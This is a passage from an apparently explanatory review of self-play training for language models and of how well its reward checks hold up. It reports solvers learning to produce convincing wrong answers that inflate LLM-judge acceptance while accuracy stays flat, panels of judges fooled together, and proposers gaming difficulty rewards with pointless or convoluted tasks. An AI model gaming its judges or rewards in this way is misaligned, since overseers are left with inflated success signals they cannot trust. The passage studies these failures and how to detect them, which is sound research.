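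The gap on the training tasks is the earliest warning sign, and anyone with an interpreter can compute it. The researchers suspect that continued practice on stored tasks kept test accuracy up for a while, but they have no full explanation. The exact thresholds deserve little weight. In another run, a 5% leak that began after 150 steps of strict filtering left accuracy at 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 without the leak. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the start.

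The collapse at 40% is surprising given a theory of noisy marking that Pu and colleagues cite, which predicts that learning should survive as long as valid tasks get through more often than invalid ones. That is true of any leak below 100%. But the theory assumes a fixed set of tasks, whereas in self-play bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next, so errors lead to more errors.

The solver stopped improving even with the strictest filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and the solver stalled once it had exhausted the stored tasks. Loosening the filter did not help.

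This kind of filter checks only whether a program behaves consistently, so it will always pass a consistent program that is too long for the solver to follow. Two runs are also a weak test of consistency, since a program that gives its usual output nine times in ten will pass 82% of the time.

### Judges that score what they see

When no interpreter can check an answer, a trainer may use a language model as a judge, showing it the question and the solver's answer but no answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, graded them, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After a second round with new problems, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the official answers, which neither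 the solver nor the judge had seen.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy fell slightly from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed almost constant. The judge's reward, not the training algorithm, therefore caused the inflation.

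The size of the gap depends on how often the solver is wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \leq 1 - a$$

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. In a test with reasoning on, accuracy began at 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086. The main result is therefore a poor guide to models that are usually right. But a proposer rewarded for difficulty pushes the solver's success rate toward a quarter, so the gap could be as large as 0.75.

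### Whether more judges help

Asking several judges did not solve the problem. Zhou assembled a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as correct only if all three accepted it. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards; the average afterwards across all three runs was 65%. A larger, 14-billion-parameter judge from the solver's own family accepted 77%.

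After self-play, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, about 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three. The actual figure was higher because the judges tended to accept the same ones. Zhou explains that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer look more plausible makes all of them more likely to accept it. No voting rule that counts each acceptance in an answer's favour can remove this shared error.

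Training the solver against the whole panel made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. A held-out judge that works the same way as the training judges is therefore no safeguard. Similarly, a held-out exploiter in Go was informative only if it could find something new.

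The inflation is not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model from another family, it appeared in three of five runs.

### Judges that answer first

A small change in procedure worked much better than adding judges. A judge told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the solver's answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the solver's answer in both cases. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished gave about the same result on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

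A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem exceeded that limit tenfold, which suggests that seeing the answer influenced its solution.

When Zhou used the hidden-answer method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The check removed the false gain, but accuracy stayed flat.

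The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and the experiment made such a judge easy to provide. The same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge but about 20% as the solver, because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning in the solver role. A solver working at the limit of its ability would have no such judge unless the trainer had a stronger model. Zhou also tested judges on programming problems, having each choose among 16 candidate programs and measuring how far its acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Writing its own solution first reduced this excess from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't work for essays.

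### A verifier trained on its own votes

A trainer could try to improve an error-prone judge along with the solver. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about long documents. One model writes questions with reference answers, answers them, and verifies whether each response means the same as the reference. As verifier, it makes eight yes-or-no judgements and takes the majority. Each judgement earns a reward if it agrees with that majority.

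This is the agreement reward again, and on its own it would teach the verifier to repeat its errors more consistently. Yang and colleagues therefore add a rule that checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the response. They train the verifier on votes whose outcome agrees with the rule's result, hoping that what it learns will carry over to correct answers worded differently. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on document benchmarks when they removed parts of the system.

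| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 |
| Full system | 47.2 |
| Verifier frozen | 46.8 |
| Verifier trained without the rule as a filter | 45.7 |
| No verifier, only the rule | 44.0 |

Training the verifier on its own unfiltered votes was worse than not training it. With the filter, training added 0.4 points, too little to show that self-training helps. Most of the verifier's value came from recognising correct answers that the rule had missed.

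The solver gets full reward if *either* the rule or the verifier accepts its response. This reduces unfair rejections but doesn't prevent wrong acceptances. Neither check can detect a mistake in the reference answer, because both treat it as correct. Yang and colleagues expect most questions with wrong references to have success rates near zero or one, where the question writer gets little reward. That would discourage such questions but wouldn't identify them.

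### Formal verification

Running a program, as *Absolute Zero* does, shows its output for one input, whereas a formal verifier can prove that the program is correct for every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds self-play around Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program and the steps of a proof that it meets the specification, and Verus checks the proof.

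The verifier Verus is *sound*, meaning that any program it accepts meets the specification, assuming Verus itself has no bugs. Passing ordinary tests doesn't guarantee this. If the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test uses the number 3, a program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else will pass. Verus is also incomplete, meaning that it rejects some correct programs. Wilf and colleagues therefore train the solver only on accepted programs, so a mistaken rejection wastes an example but doesn't penalise the solver for a correct solution.

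The experiment started with a 3-billion-parameter model and 274 specifications translated from another language. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over five runs. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems that were not used in this training.

| Method | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, prompted with examples | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
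| Training on the starting problems only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Self-play with verification | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Training on the new tasks helped very little without verification, and on HumanEval the model did worse than one trained on only the starting problems. When verification was added, the gains carried over to both sets of held-out problems. This is the best evidence here that self-play can work when the grading is reliable.

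This experiment is weaker evidence that verification makes rewarding a proposer for the solver's failures safe, because its proposer earned no reward. The proposer saw examples labelled with the solver's success rate and wrote equal numbers of easy, medium, hard and seemingly impossible problems. When the researchers asked it for only hard problems, the average over all benchmarks dropped from 43.3 to 41.7, so concentrating on the solver's weaknesses was slightly worse than practising at every level, even with perfect marking.

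The guarantee also covers only whether a program meets its specification. If a specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Wilf and colleagues check that each specification is well formed, and fewer than half of the proposer's distinct specifications passed, but a well-formed specification can still describe the wrong behavior.

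### Correct answers to useless questions

The checks cover different parts of the process, and their blind spots overlap in one place.

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Running each program twice | Programs that crash or often change their output | Wrong answers, pointless tasks |
| Judge scoring an answer it sees | Implausible answers | Convincing mistakes, pointless tasks |
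| Judge that answers first | Most wrong answers to problems it can solve | Mistakes it would also make, pointless tasks |
| Formal verifier | Any solution that breaks the specification | A faulty specification, pointless tasks |
| Test on held-out problems | Lack of progress in the skills it covers | Losses in other skills |

A proposer can therefore write tasks that pass a perfect verifier but teach the solver nothing. In *CompassPlay*, the verifier accepted copied theorems because their proofs were valid. Generating more verified tasks does not always help. When Wilf and colleagues had the proposer write 32,000 problems a round instead of 4,000, the solver's score on MBPP rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but its score on HumanEval stayed at about 14%.

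The problem is clearest in long runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prove the 3,323 Lean theorems that *CompassPlay* also used as targets. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote a related practice theorem and earned a difficulty reward for it. Over time, the proposer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", which was far less common among the targets. The solver's proofs of these theorems were correct, but practising on them did not help it prove the targets.

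Bailey and colleagues countered this with a "Guide", a copy of the original model that scores how relevant each practice theorem is to its target and how clearly it is written. They multiplied the difficulty reward by this score. With the Guide, the share of "or" statements stayed close to that of the targets. By fitting a curve to the results, they estimated that the share of targets solved would eventually be 7% higher than with the best method that used no practice theorems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a model almost a hundred times larger did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model, because it had practised on the targets in every round.

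The Guide scores the proposer's theorems, so the proposer might learn to write theorems that merely look useful. The Guide also depended on researchers, who read the output of a long trial run and told it to mark down the flaws they found. In the main run, its scores started high and stayed high, which could mean either that the theorems remained good or that the proposer had learned to exploit the Guide. The small share of convoluted statements and the extra targets solved favour the first explanation, at least over 200 rounds.
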